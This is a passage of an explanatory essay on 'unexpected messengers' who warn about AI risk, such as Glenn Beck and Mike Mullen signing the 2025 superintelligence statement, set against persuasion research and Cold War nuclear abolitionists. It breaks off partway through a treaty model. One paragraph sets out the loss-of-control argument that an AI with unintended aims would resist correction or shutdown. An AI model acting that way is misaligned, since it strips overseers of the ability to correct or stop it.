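# Unexpected Messengers for AI Risk

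## What an unexpected messenger is, and who usually warns about AI

An unexpected messenger is someone who gives a warning that the audience would not expect from that kind of person, such as a Republican who campaigns on climate change or a general who wants to abolish nuclear weapons. Campaigners on many subjects have looked for such messengers, believing that they can persuade people the usual advocates cannot. Some campaigners are now looking for them to warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

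On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a thirty-word call for a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance at nearly all mental tasks. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and has worked for years on how to keep AI systems under control, signed it. Glenn Beck, a conservative American broadcaster, also signed, as did Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. The CBS News article *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* counted Beck, but not Russell, among the "surprises" on the list.

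In Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck's URGENT warning* (August 2026), Beck compares the present moment to a ship in the pull of a black hole, too far in to reverse its engines. Beck is here a *counter-stereotypical messenger*, a speaker whose message is the opposite of what the audience expects from that speaker's group, interests or record. The definition depends on the audience, and a regular listener to Beck's programme may no longer find his warning odd.

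The same broadcast shows why real speakers make difficult test cases. Beck first recommended keeping China from controlling how AI turns out, and then said that towns should bargain hard with companies that want to build data centres there. Neither point is in the thirty-word statement that Beck and Russell both signed. A listener who came away worried might have been responding to Beck himself or to what he said about China. The *messenger effect* therefore means only the change in an audience's view that comes from who supposedly speaks, with the words held constant.

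### Surprise, trust, membership and cost

People discussing unexpected messengers tend to conflate four qualities: being surprising, being trusted, being an *in-group messenger*, and *speaking against interest*. An in-group messenger shares the audience's party, faith or profession, whether or not the message is a surprise. Speaking against interest means saying something that would harm the speaker's finances, career or standing if people believed it. A campaign's ideal recruit would have all four qualities, but a speaker can have any one of them alone.

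Steve Bannon, the former Trump aide, also signed the October statement. His signature surprises a Democrat who dislikes him, but the Democrat does not trust him, shares no group with him and cannot see that he gave up anything by signing. A family doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking has the patient's trust, but the advice is predictable, the doctor belongs to a different social group, and the doctor loses nothing by giving it. A party chairman who tells members that the other party is ruining the country belongs to their group, but they have heard the message before, he loses nothing by repeating it, and many of them may not trust him.

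It is harder to picture a messenger who has something to lose by speaking out but lacks the other traits, though the October list has a fair example. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories. They asked for a ban on something that leading AI companies openly aim to build, and they might lose their jobs if they got it. A listener who already thinks all AI researchers are doom-mongers will be neither surprised nor reassured, and will not see them as his own kind of people.

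Experiments suggest that a messenger can surprise people without gaining their trust. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, gave 66 students at Ohio State University the opening of a letter about who should get a university scholarship. For some readers, the writer was a finalist who argued either for himself or for a rival. Readers trusted him more when he backed the rival (1.86 against 0.83, on a scale from −3 to +3). For other readers, the scholarships would go to a whole group, and the writer, a Black student whose parents were not alumni, argued either for minority students or for the children of alumni. Readers were very surprised when he backed the other group, but they did not trust him more. He scored 0.87, against 1.36 when he argued for his own group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A follow-up with 48 people added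 white children of alumni who argued for minority students, and again found that backing the other group surprised readers a lot but did not increase their trust.

Petty and colleagues propose that giving up one's own scholarship is easily read as honesty, while arguing against one's own group can look like either fairness or disloyalty. The samples were small, and the students were judging a stranger on a matter that did not affect them. In the first experiment, the readers belonged to neither of the competing groups, so it doesn't show how the writer's own side would have reacted. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a surprising speaker is automatically credible. A Republican who breaks with other Republicans over AI is much closer to the student who argued against his group than to the finalist who gave up the scholarship. Surprise might still help in another way, such as by getting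 people to read the arguments more closely.

Other writers have defined the categories more loosely. Glaeser and Sunstein (2014), in *Does More Speech Correct Falsehoods?*, recommend "surprising validators", people whom an audience finds credible and cannot easily dismiss when they bring unwelcome news. Their examples include a former member of the National Rifle Association who advocates gun control, and a pro-business speaker who calls climate change a serious problem. They also cite an experiment in which conservatives came to support a generous welfare policy after learning that 90 percent of Republicans in the House of Representatives backed it. Party loyalty alone would explain that last result. "Counter-stereotypical messenger" is a more useful term for asking whether audiences believe such people because, unlike "surprising validator", it doesn't assume that they do.

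### The risk, and the people who usually warn about it

*AI risk* here means the risk that advanced AI causes catastrophe, either because people lose control of it or because somebody misuses it. The argument about control is roughly that developers train an AI system on vast amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand, so they cannot look up what it is aiming at. A system whose aim differed from the one its developers intended would have a reason to resist correction or shutdown, since either would stop it from reaching that aim. People can catch and fix such a fault while the system is weaker than they are, but they might not be able to with a superintelligence. Misuse is a risk because a system that can do the work of an expert biologist or hacker can also do it for a terrorist.

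Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun reply that a machine has no built-in wish to preserve itself. People also disagree about how soon this will matter, and some forecasts have become very short. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November 2026 for the military news site Defense One that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up AI research.

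This warning usually comes from AI safety researchers, prominent computer scientists, and the charities that fund and publicise safety work. In a typical example from the first group, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, from September 2026, reports an estimate for the next ten years by a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic. The best known of the computer scientists are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who share a Turing Award, the highest prize in their field, for work that helped create modern AI. The Future of Life Institute, one of the charities, funds doctoral fellowships in AI safety. Its early backers included Elon Musk and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Bannon, Tech Icons Join Call to Halt Superintelligent AI Development*.

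These people now reach new audiences. In *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Escalates with Dire Warnings from Tech World*, Brothers (2026) introduced a Fox News Radio discussion of a former Anthropic employee's warning by noting that politicians and pundits had begun to echo such talk. Five days later Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety group, was a guest on *The AI Point of No Return* (2026), an episode of The Sean Hannity Show, which has a large conservative following. The audience was unusual for Soares, but he was still a usual messenger, making the argument that safety researchers typically make. Hannity would have been an unexpected messenger if he had given the warning himself.

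Many people do not believe the usual messengers, for reasons of varying quality. One reason is money. As CBS News pointed out, companies trying to build superintelligence sometimes exaggerate what their products can do, which makes them easier to sell, so a cynical listener can hear "our technology might end the world" as an advertisement. Another reason is conduct. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking companies to pause work on more powerful AI. None of the major companies paused, and Musk, the letter's most prominent signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

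Other critics think the warnings are a distraction. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, accused the tech world of inventing "imaginary doomsday scenarios" while ignoring a real one between two nuclear powers. Some criticism is political. Shortly before the October statement came out, David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

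A speaker's politics can affect how people receive a proposal, even when they share the speaker's worry. Less than a year after Beck signed a call for outright prohibition, Blaze Media, which Beck co-founded, published an article on a bill from Bernie Sanders. *Can this new Bernie Sanders bill stop 'superintelligence'?* (Chapados, 2026) suggested that the bill might turn out to be "bloated leftism". Chapados is not Beck, and a bill has details to object to that a thirty-word statement lacks. But the article's summary calls Sanders "the socialist senator", and it is hard to believe that a Republican's bill would have got the same reception.

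*Discounting* means lowering one's opinion of a speaker in order to avoid accepting an unwelcome message. Some of the doubts described above are good sense rather than discounting, such as suspicion of a company that profits from hype. The two can look identical to an observer, and listeners may not know which one they are doing. Those who recruit people like Beck and Mullen hope to avoid both reactions, because these messengers are not AI researchers with a field to promote and their audiences have no ready-made reason to dismiss them.

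### The statements of 2023 and 2025

Two short public documents come up often in this subject. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released the first, the *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence, the signatories declare that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI deserves the same priority worldwide as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. They propose no policy. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice the concern and to show people who held it how many others did.

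Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories on the day the extinction statement was released. Most of the prominent ones could claim professional knowledge of AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with Hinton, Bengio and the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. Further down the list were some less predictable names, including professors at Chinese universities, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, and Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations. An executive's warning that his own industry could kill everyone is also hard to interpret, because he might be speaking against his own interest or might be advertising.

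The second document, which Beck, Mullen and Russell signed, is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. It demands that nobody develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Its preamble lists worries ranging from people losing their economic usefulness and civil liberties to national security and extinction, so people with quite different fears could sign it.

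The signatories also interpreted the proposal differently. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the organiser's own account of the launch, collects their comments. Russell wrote that the proposal was not really a ban, only a requirement for adequate safety measures, which would allow superintelligence if those measures were in place. The actor Stephen Fry seems to rule that out, since he called superintelligence "a frontier too far" and thought it uncontrollable by definition. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating it immoral and completely unnecessary.

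The letter was meant to bring together a wide range of names. Besides the scientists, the signatories included Bannon; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser; Walter Kim, another evangelical leader; Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI; Prince Harry and Meghan; and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. CBS News said Bannon and Beck were included to appeal to President Trump's political movement, at a time when Trump's own staff wanted fewer limits on AI. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The center is an ally, but the list supports its claim fairly well.

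The heads of the big AI companies were harder to persuade this time. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told CBS News that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers without expecting them to sign. The sentence some of them had signed in 2023 required nothing of them, while the new statement would have stopped their work.

More than 800 public figures had signed at the launch, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*. The Future of Life Institute reported almost 65,000 signatures in its newsletter for that month. By July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, so the great majority of the signatures came soon after the launch.

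### Speaking, being believed, and changing minds

The signatures of Beck, Mullen and several others show that unexpected people do speak about AI risk. Learning whether audiences find them credible requires asking the audiences. The best evidence on whether these messengers change anyone's view comes from giving people the same words under different names and comparing their answers.

Beck did not necessarily persuade the listeners who support the ban. The institute released a poll of American adults alongside the October statement. Transformer reported that 30% of them thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% wanted it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. A Beck listener who supports the ban may well have been in that 64% before Beck spoke about it.

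## Why a surprising source persuades, 1966 to 2017

Beck and Russell signed the same thirty words, so a listener who is persuaded by Beck's signature but not by Russell's has learned something from who signed. Psychologists explain this by saying that the listener works out why the speaker gave the warning, while economists and political scientists say the listener works out how likely the speaker was to give it if it were false. On either account, a surprising warning can be strong evidence, but only under conditions that real messengers often don't meet.

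### The criminal and the candidate

In the best-known early experiment, from 1966, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had participants read an argument that the courts should have more power or less, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded people very little when he argued for weaker courts, but was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*, a psychology textbook, attributes this to trust, since people tend to believe a speaker who has nothing to gain. But a criminal who wants stronger courts is surprising and is also arguing for something that could lengthen his own sentence, so the result can't show whether people were persuaded by the surprise or by his arguing against his own interest.

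Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken ran a more careful experiment, published in 1978. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978), a master's thesis that Eagly supervised, describes the set-up. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech supporting the overhaul. The experimenters varied what participants knew about his past work (for industrial or environmental interests) and his audience (company workers, or a mix of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism).

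The lawyer's past gave readers a reason to suspect *knowledge bias* (that he had a one-sided picture of the facts), and his audience gave them a reason to suspect *reporting bias* (that he would not say what he really thought). Readers judged the environmental lawyer who gave an environmental speech to be sincere but one-sided, and the candidate who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear to be insincere. Both were less persuasive than a candidate who took a position readers did not expect.

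The usual messengers on AI risk face both suspicions. Audiences may suspect knowledge bias in a safety researcher who has spent a career among worried colleagues, and reporting bias in a chief executive with a product to sell. A new messenger who avoids one suspicion may still face the other.

### How the listener gets from the speaker to the facts

Eagly and her colleagues were applying *attribution theory*, which concerns how people explain one another's behaviour. Listeners use what they know about a speaker and the occasion to predict what the speaker will say. If the prediction is wrong, which is called an *expectancy violation*, they look for a reason. It could be the speaker's character and background, the pressure of the situation, or the facts.

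When a lawyer with environmental clients gives an environmental speech about a river, listeners can attribute it to his background without considering the river's condition. If an industry lawyer gives the same speech, they infer that the facts were strong enough to overcome the bias they would expect from his background. The psychologist Harold Kelley called this inference the augmentation principle. Listeners conclude that the speaker is not biased, and this conclusion changes their opinion.

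The argument works by elimination, so it fails whenever the listener can think of another explanation. He may decide that the speaker wants attention, has a grudge against old allies, or has misunderstood the subject. Wood thought this especially likely when the speaker's position is very far from the listener's own. The listener may then refuse to consider that the facts led the speaker to it, and she predicted that he would see the speaker as biased even if the position surprised him. This is a serious worry for warnings about human extinction, because someone who finds the idea absurd might sooner doubt an admiral's judgment than believe his warning.

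Wood listed nine earlier studies, going back to 1942, in which speakers who defied expectations generally seemed more honest or impartial and persuaded more people. She noted that the effect did not always appear. In one 1968 experiment, a speaker who said the predictable thing lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive as a speaker about whom the audience knew nothing. Few of the studies had measured what participants expected, and few had asked them why they thought the speaker had taken his position. The studies therefore support the claim that surprising speakers are more persuasive, but provide much less evidence about the reasoning that makes audiences trust them.

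### Biased advisers and peacemaking hawks

A perfectly rational listener would also pay attention to surprise. The political scientist Randall Calvert showed this in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), a mathematical model of a decision maker relying on imperfect advice. Suppose a president leans towards an invasion and has a general who favours nearly all invasions. The president learns almost nothing if the general supports the invasion, but the general's opposition may be enough to make the president cancel it, because he would oppose it only after very bad news. A neutral adviser opposes invasions more often, so that adviser's opposition is weaker evidence.

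In Calvert's model, it can therefore be sensible to consult people who share one's bias, though doing so usually looks like a failure of reasoning. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, where leaders have an especially strong interest in advance warning of a disaster because they will take the blame for it.

*When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) moved the argument from advisers to elected leaders. Its examples of hawks who took large steps towards peace are Richard Nixon and the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin. In its model, voters know less than the politician about the state of the world and are also unsure of the politician's ideology. If a dove proposes a treaty, voters cannot tell whether the situation calls for one or the dove just likes treaties. If a hawk proposes the same treaty, the situation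 is the more likely explanation. Under some conditions, the more out of character a policy is, the better the incumbent's chances of re-election. Voters might instead conclude that the politician was less hawkish than they had thought.

This kind of signal is most useful when people disagree about facts. Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguish issues that depend on information, on which everyone could potentially agree, from issues that depend on values, on which agreement is impossible. AI risk involves both. The likelihood of a catastrophe depends on information, and a well-informed sceptic's change of mind is evidence about it. Whether to accept a small chance of catastrophe for the sake of new medicines is largely a question of values, which the sceptic's conversion doesn't settle.

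In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argue that a listener should learn from a speaker only if the listener believes the speaker knows something useful and has a reason to expect honesty. That reason can be shared interests, the risk that somebody will check the claim, a penalty for lying, or a visible sacrifice made in order to speak. Lupia and McCubbins do not include surprise among these reasons. A broadcaster who knows no more about AI than his audience fails the knowledge condition, however surprising it is to hear the warning from him.

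### What a costly signal adds

A *costly signal* is a statement or act that is believable because a person who did not mean it would not accept the loss it brings. An engineer who gives up valuable shares to criticise the company has sent one, provided that someone faking the criticism would have kept the shares. The audience must be able to see the loss, and the loss must be greater than whatever the person gains. A defector who loses old friends but gains a book contract and a large new following may have gained more than they lost.

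A source can surprise people without sacrificing much, as Bannon did when he signed the October statement. An activist who goes to prison for the tenth time sacrifices a great deal, but nobody is surprised.

Personal sacrifice and a surprising background also remove different doubts. Sacrifice shows that the speaker is sincere, so it addresses what Eagly and her colleagues called reporting bias. It doesn't address knowledge bias, and many people have suffered for false beliefs. A surprising background helps more with knowledge bias, because it suggests that the speaker did not simply absorb the view from his surroundings. The best messenger would have both, like an industry lawyer who loses his clients over the speech about the river.

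### A worked example

Suppose an expected advocate, such as a safety campaigner, would warn about a danger with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.6 if it were not. He may be honest but inclined to see danger. Suppose also that an unexpected speaker would warn with probability 0.2 if the danger were real and 0.02 if it were not. The *likelihood ratio*, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how far the warning should move a rational listener. It is 1.5 for the advocate and 10 for the unexpected speaker.

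A listener who initially thinks there is a 10% chance of danger has odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio. The advocate's warning has a ratio of 1.5, which raises the odds to 1.5 to 9, or about 14%. The unexpected speaker's warning has a ratio of 10, which raises the odds to 10 to 9, or about 53%.

| What the listener observes | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief moves from 10% to |
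|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected advocate warns | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Unexpected speaker warns | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 53% |
| Expected advocate stays silent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 3% |
| Unexpected speaker stays silent | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 8% |

Silence is also evidence. If the safety campaigner said nothing about a new technology, that would be quite reassuring, but the unexpected speaker's silence is weak evidence because he is usually silent anyway.

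The likelihood ratio of 10 depends on the unexpected speaker's warning being both rare and responsive to the facts. A contrarian who says shocking things at random might give the same warning 2% of the time whether or not the danger was real. That warning would be rarer than the unexpected speaker's, but its likelihood ratio would be 1, so the listener should ignore it.

The example also assumes that the listener came across the unexpected speaker by chance, and a campaign that recruits such people breaks that assumption. Suppose it approaches fifty, who decide independently. Even if there is no danger, the chance that at least one agrees to warn is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the danger is real, at least one almost certainly will. A listener who learns only that the campaign found someone should therefore use a ratio of about 1.6, hardly better than the ordinary advocate's. The unexpected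 speaker is much more convincing if he came forward on his own, or if the campaign can show that few people turned it down.

Repetition also reduces a speaker's *surprise value*, the part of their persuasive force that comes from being unexpected. Once an audience knows that the speaker gives this warning, hearing it again adds almost nothing.

### Newspapers that endorse the other side

Newspaper endorsements in American presidential elections offer a test with real voters. Chiang and Knight expressed Calvert's insight as a formula in *Media Bias and Influence* (2009, published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2011). In their model, each newspaper sees a noisy signal of which candidate is better, measured on a standard scale. It endorses the Democrat if the signal is above a threshold *p*, which is high for a right-leaning newspaper and low for a left-leaning one. Readers know the threshold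 but not the signal. A Democratic endorsement should shift their estimate of the candidates in proportion to φ(*p*) / (1 − Φ(*p*)), where φ is the height of the bell curve at *p* and Φ is the area to its left. For a Republican endorsement, the weight is φ(*p*) / Φ(*p*).

The economists estimated a 90% probability that the New York Times would endorse the Democrat in 2000, based on the newspaper's ownership and its readers' preferences. At that probability, the formulas give its endorsement of Al Gore a weight of about 0.2. They would have given an endorsement of George W. Bush about 1.8, nine times as much.

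To see whether readers behave like this, Chiang and Knight used daily surveys from the 2000 and 2004 campaigns. Among 32,014 respondents who had named the newspaper they read most, they compared readers interviewed before an endorsement with similar readers interviewed after it. They estimated that the New York Times's endorsement of Gore and the Dallas Morning News's endorsement of Bush each won over less than 1% of readers. The most surprising endorsements among the twenty largest newspapers, from the Denver Post and the Chicago Sun-Times, won over about 3%. When Chiang and Knight treated all endorsements as equally credible, they found only a small effect that could have been chance.

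The model produces the figures for individual newspapers, so they are not independent evidence for it. An obvious alternative explanation is that a predictable newspaper has few readers left to convert. Chiang and Knight checked this by looking only at moderate readers, and found a stronger effect. But the result was only weakly significant when they allowed each newspaper's readers to have their own trend over the campaign. In an earlier draft, Knight and Chiang (2008) predicted endorsements from the politics of everyone in the newspaper's area instead of its readers, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. The study gives the theory decent support, but a shift of 3% is far smaller than the jump from 10% to 53% in the made-up example.

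### A Republican on "death panels"

In 2009 a rumour spread that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels" to decide which patients deserved care. The plan would actually have paid doctors for advising patients about end-of-life choices. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, Berinsky (2017) tested ways of correcting the rumour with a *survey experiment*, which randomly gives respondents different versions of a text so that researchers can compare their answers.

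In May 2010, 1,701 American adults read one of four news stories or no story at all. One story contained only the rumour. Another added a correction backed by the American Medical Association and AARP, the main lobby for older Americans. The other two included the correction and a quotation rejecting the rumour, either from the Republican senator John Isakson or from the Democratic congressman Earl Blumenauer. The quotations were real, so their wording differed, but 1,354 people in a later check found them equally forceful. Berinsky focused on the 55% of respondents who passed two tests of careful reading, and interviewed many of them again about a week later.

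| Version | Rejected the rumour, all respondents | Rejected it, careful readers | Rejected it a week later, careful readers | Supported the reform, careful readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 50% | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| Rumour only | 45% | 46% | 43% | 42% |
| Rumour and neutral correction | 57% | 60% | 51% | 46% |
| Same, plus Republican | 58% | 69% | 58% | 48% |
| Same, plus Democrat | 54% | 60% | 53% | 37% |

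Berinsky concludes that the Republican was the most effective corrector. Among careful readers, the Republican beat the Democrat by nine percentage points, but a gap that size could easily be chance (p = 0.147). Among all respondents, the gap was four points. A week later, the group that had read the Republican's correction was one point ahead of the people who had read nothing.

The result on support for the reform is firmer. Among careful readers, 48% of those who saw the Republican's quotation supported the reform, compared with 37% of those who saw the Democrat's, a statistically significant difference. But 48% is no higher than the 51% among people who read no story. The Republican's advantage seems to have come largely from avoiding the backlash that the Democrat provoked.

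Isakson was also a less clear example of a surprising source than he appears. He had helped draft the end-of-life provisions, so a reader who knew that could think he was defending his own work. And he was telling people not to be afraid, which may be easier than telling them to worry.

Some people are hard to reach with any correction. Nyhan, Reifler and Ubel (2013) found that correcting the death-panel claim made supporters of Sarah Palin who knew a lot about politics more likely to believe it. People who follow politics closely are probably also best able to think of a bad motive for a Republican's dissent.

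### Rival explanations

Shared group membership might explain some of these results without any reasoning about motives. A Republican may believe Isakson because Isakson is one too. If so, the senator should have persuaded Republicans and had little effect on Democrats. Berinsky found that Isakson's correction worked best among both Republicans and Democrats, which counts against this explanation, although the partisan groups were too small for firm conclusions.

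General trust in the speaker is harder to rule out, since people may listen to an admiral on AI because they trust admirals on everything. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people at first resisted material from sources they considered untrustworthy, then came to accept it as they forgot where they had read it. If trust were the only reason people listened to the admiral, he would be just as persuasive when he asked for a bigger navy. Comparing the same speaker on both sides of a question is therefore a good test, and the 1966 experiment made this comparison. Its criminal had the same bad reputation whichever side he argued, but he persuaded people on only one of them.

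Petty and colleagues think the surprise might instead make people pay closer attention to the argument. People who care about a subject judge a message differently from people who don't. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) found that students who expected to discuss a topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and that liking the speaker made no difference. If an unexpected messenger makes people pay attention as those students did, he should persuade more than an ordinary advocate when his arguments are strong and less when they are weak. If listeners are instead reasoning about his motives, he should have an advantage even with mediocre arguments.

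An experiment could separate these explanations by presenting the same warning while varying whether the speaker is expected to give it, whether the speaker belongs to the audience's group, and whether the arguments are strong or weak. It could also tell half the participants that the speaker was paid. If surprise persuades because people can find no motive except the facts, the payment should remove most of the advantage. Later experiments, on hawks who support arms control and on Republicans and military officers who warn about climate change, have tried parts of this design.

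## Cold War hawks turned nuclear abolitionists, 1996 to 2019

Between 1996 and 2007, several Americans who had spent their careers building up, commanding or defending the country's nuclear arsenal called for its abolition. They are probably the closest precedent for an admiral who warns about superintelligence. They became well known and persuaded many of their peers and a president, but the United States still has nuclear weapons.

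### A general, a strategist and a defence secretary

General George Lee Butler headed the Strategic Air Command and then its successor, the US Strategic Command, which put him in charge of all the Air Force's and Navy's long-range nuclear weapons. When he retired in February 1994, he resolved not to speak publicly about national security. In October 1996, he announced in *General Lee Butler's address to The State of the World Forum* that he was breaking that resolution, and two months later he made his full case to journalists in Washington.

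Butler (1996), in *National Press Club Remarks*, called himself a former "staunch advocate of nuclear deterrence" who had certified hundreds of crews and approved thousands of targets. He now wanted the United States to commit unequivocally to eliminating nuclear arsenals. He argued that deterrence assumes a hostile opponent and Russia was no longer one, so keeping large forces on alert in case the Soviet hardliners came back might help bring them back. He also doubted that other countries would keep renouncing nuclear weapons while a handful of states held on to theirs.

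General Andrew Goodpaster, a former supreme allied commander in Europe, spoke alongside him. Goodpaster was the less surprising of the two, since his views on nuclear risk had long been public. According to the Minnesota Daily's *Two former top generals urge nuclear disarmament*, about 60 retired generals and admirals from around the world backed the call, including Charles Horner, who had commanded the coalition's air forces in the 1991 Gulf War.

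In a 1998 speech published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, Butler said he had hoped his unusual experience would help make abolition a legitimate option. To some extent it did. The generals' statement came up in *Senate Hearing 105-159* as a sign that deterrence was "ripe for review", and Cerniello (1998) reported that 117 civilian leaders from 46 countries had issued a similar appeal. But in *General Lee Butler Addresses the Canadian Network Against Nuclear Weapons*, Butler later complained that American nuclear policy was still very much that of 1984.

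Paul Nitze took longer to change his mind, but he went further. In 1950 he led the drafting of NSC-68, which laid out America's military strategy against the Soviet Union. In the late 1970s he relentlessly attacked President Jimmy Carter from the hawkish side, according to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. He later negotiated arms agreements for Ronald Reagan. In *A Threat Mostly To Ourselves*, published in the New York Times, Nitze (1999) wrote that he saw no compelling reason why the United States should not unilaterally give up its nuclear weapons.

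His reasons were still a hawk's, and a reader could accept them without becoming more dovish. He argued that American conventional weapons could land within three feet of their targets, so nuclear weapons added nothing except the deaths of innocent people. He even recommended using conventional weapons for pre-emptive strikes on the arsenals of rogue states.

Another chapter of the biography, *No Retirement, 1989–2004*, traces Nitze's change of view to the Gulf War, which showed him what precision bombs could do. It also describes how, in June 1999, Nitze and the physicist Sidney Drell urged the Senate to ratify a treaty banning nuclear tests, hoping that their Cold War records would sway Republicans. The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, and only 7% of Republicans voted for it. The treaty might have done even worse without them, but the episode offers little support for using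 unexpected messengers.

Robert McNamara, defence secretary for seven years under John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, called American nuclear policy "immoral, illegal, militarily unnecessary, and dreadfully dangerous" in *Apocalypse Soon* (McNamara, 2005) and wanted the weapons eliminated, or nearly so. He wrote that the launch system had changed little since his time in office, when the head of the Strategic Air Command had to answer a special telephone by the third ring. If the caller reported incoming missiles, the commander had two or three minutes to decide whether the warning was real, and then about ten to brief the president, get a decision and pass it to the launch sites.

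A campaigner could have looked up most of that, but it is more convincing from someone who had advised the president. It was no longer surprising, though, because McNamara had been writing about the limits of nuclear weapons since at least 1983, when Foreign Affairs published the article that *The Military Role of Nuclear Weapons* (Bellizzi, 2013) summarises. Many people also blamed him for the Vietnam War, so a listener could attribute his change of heart to remorse.

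### Four statesmen and a treaty

On 4 January 2007 the Wall Street Journal published "A World Free of Nuclear Weapons" by two Republicans and two Democrats. George Shultz had been Reagan's secretary of state, Henry Kissinger had been Nixon's, William Perry had been Clinton's defence secretary, and Sam Nunn had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Toward a World without Nuclear Weapons* (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2011) reprinted the article with three later ones.

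The four thought nuclear weapons had been essential during the Cold War. But they thought the threat of retaliation would not deter terrorists, and that new nuclear states lacked the safeguards Washington and Moscow had built over decades. They therefore wanted the United States to adopt abolition as a goal and start on eight practical steps, such as giving leaders more warning time before a launch and halting production of material for bombs.

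Existing campaigners were delighted. Krieger (2007), in *Four Cold Warriors' plea for a nuclear-free world*, found the article amazing less for what it proposed than for who was proposing it. The Global Security Institute's *GSI eNewsletter* (2007) told supporters that the four had endorsed what it and like-minded groups had sought for years. Shultz's support was a little less surprising than the others', because Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and had discussed it with Mikhail Gorbachev at their Reykjavik summit in 1986.

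A year later the four named 14 former secretaries of state, defence secretaries and national security advisers who generally supported them, including Colin Powell and James Baker, but did not say how many other people they had asked. Senior figures in 13 countries published similar articles. By then the four had set up an organisation to promote the idea.

In Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons, while promising to keep an effective arsenal until then. He met with the four in the Oval Office the next month. In 2010 he signed New START, a treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. His Republican predecessor's treaty had set a limit of 1,700 to 2,200, and the Senate had approved it with no votes against. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, with 32% of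 Republicans in favor.

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) describes how Obama tried to win those votes by promising $80 billion to modernise the nuclear arsenal, then raising the offer to about $85 billion over ten years. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator whose approval he most wanted, still turned him down. Another Republican, Bob Corker, eventually endorsed the treaty. So did secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents, including Kissinger. But Senator Jeff Sessions distrusted Obama because of the goal he shared with Kissinger, arguing that a president who believed in eliminating nuclear weapons could not negotiate effectively.

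Shultz and colleagues had themselves called for more spending on the weapons laboratories in January 2010, several months before Obama sent the treaty to the Senate. In 2011 they added that American and Russian cuts could go only so far if other countries built up their arsenals. These positions are consistent with the 2007 article, which treated abolition as a distant goal, but they mean that "abolitionist" fits Butler and Nitze better than it fits the four statesmen.

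### Why a dove pays more

Kreps and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain Obama's trouble, and they compare the model with the history of four treaties. In the model, a country spends a share *m* of its resources on its military and its rival spends a share *r*. Each politician values the result at (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *r*). The first term is the share of resources left for peaceful uses. The second is the country's share of international influence multiplied by *g*, the politician's hawkishness.

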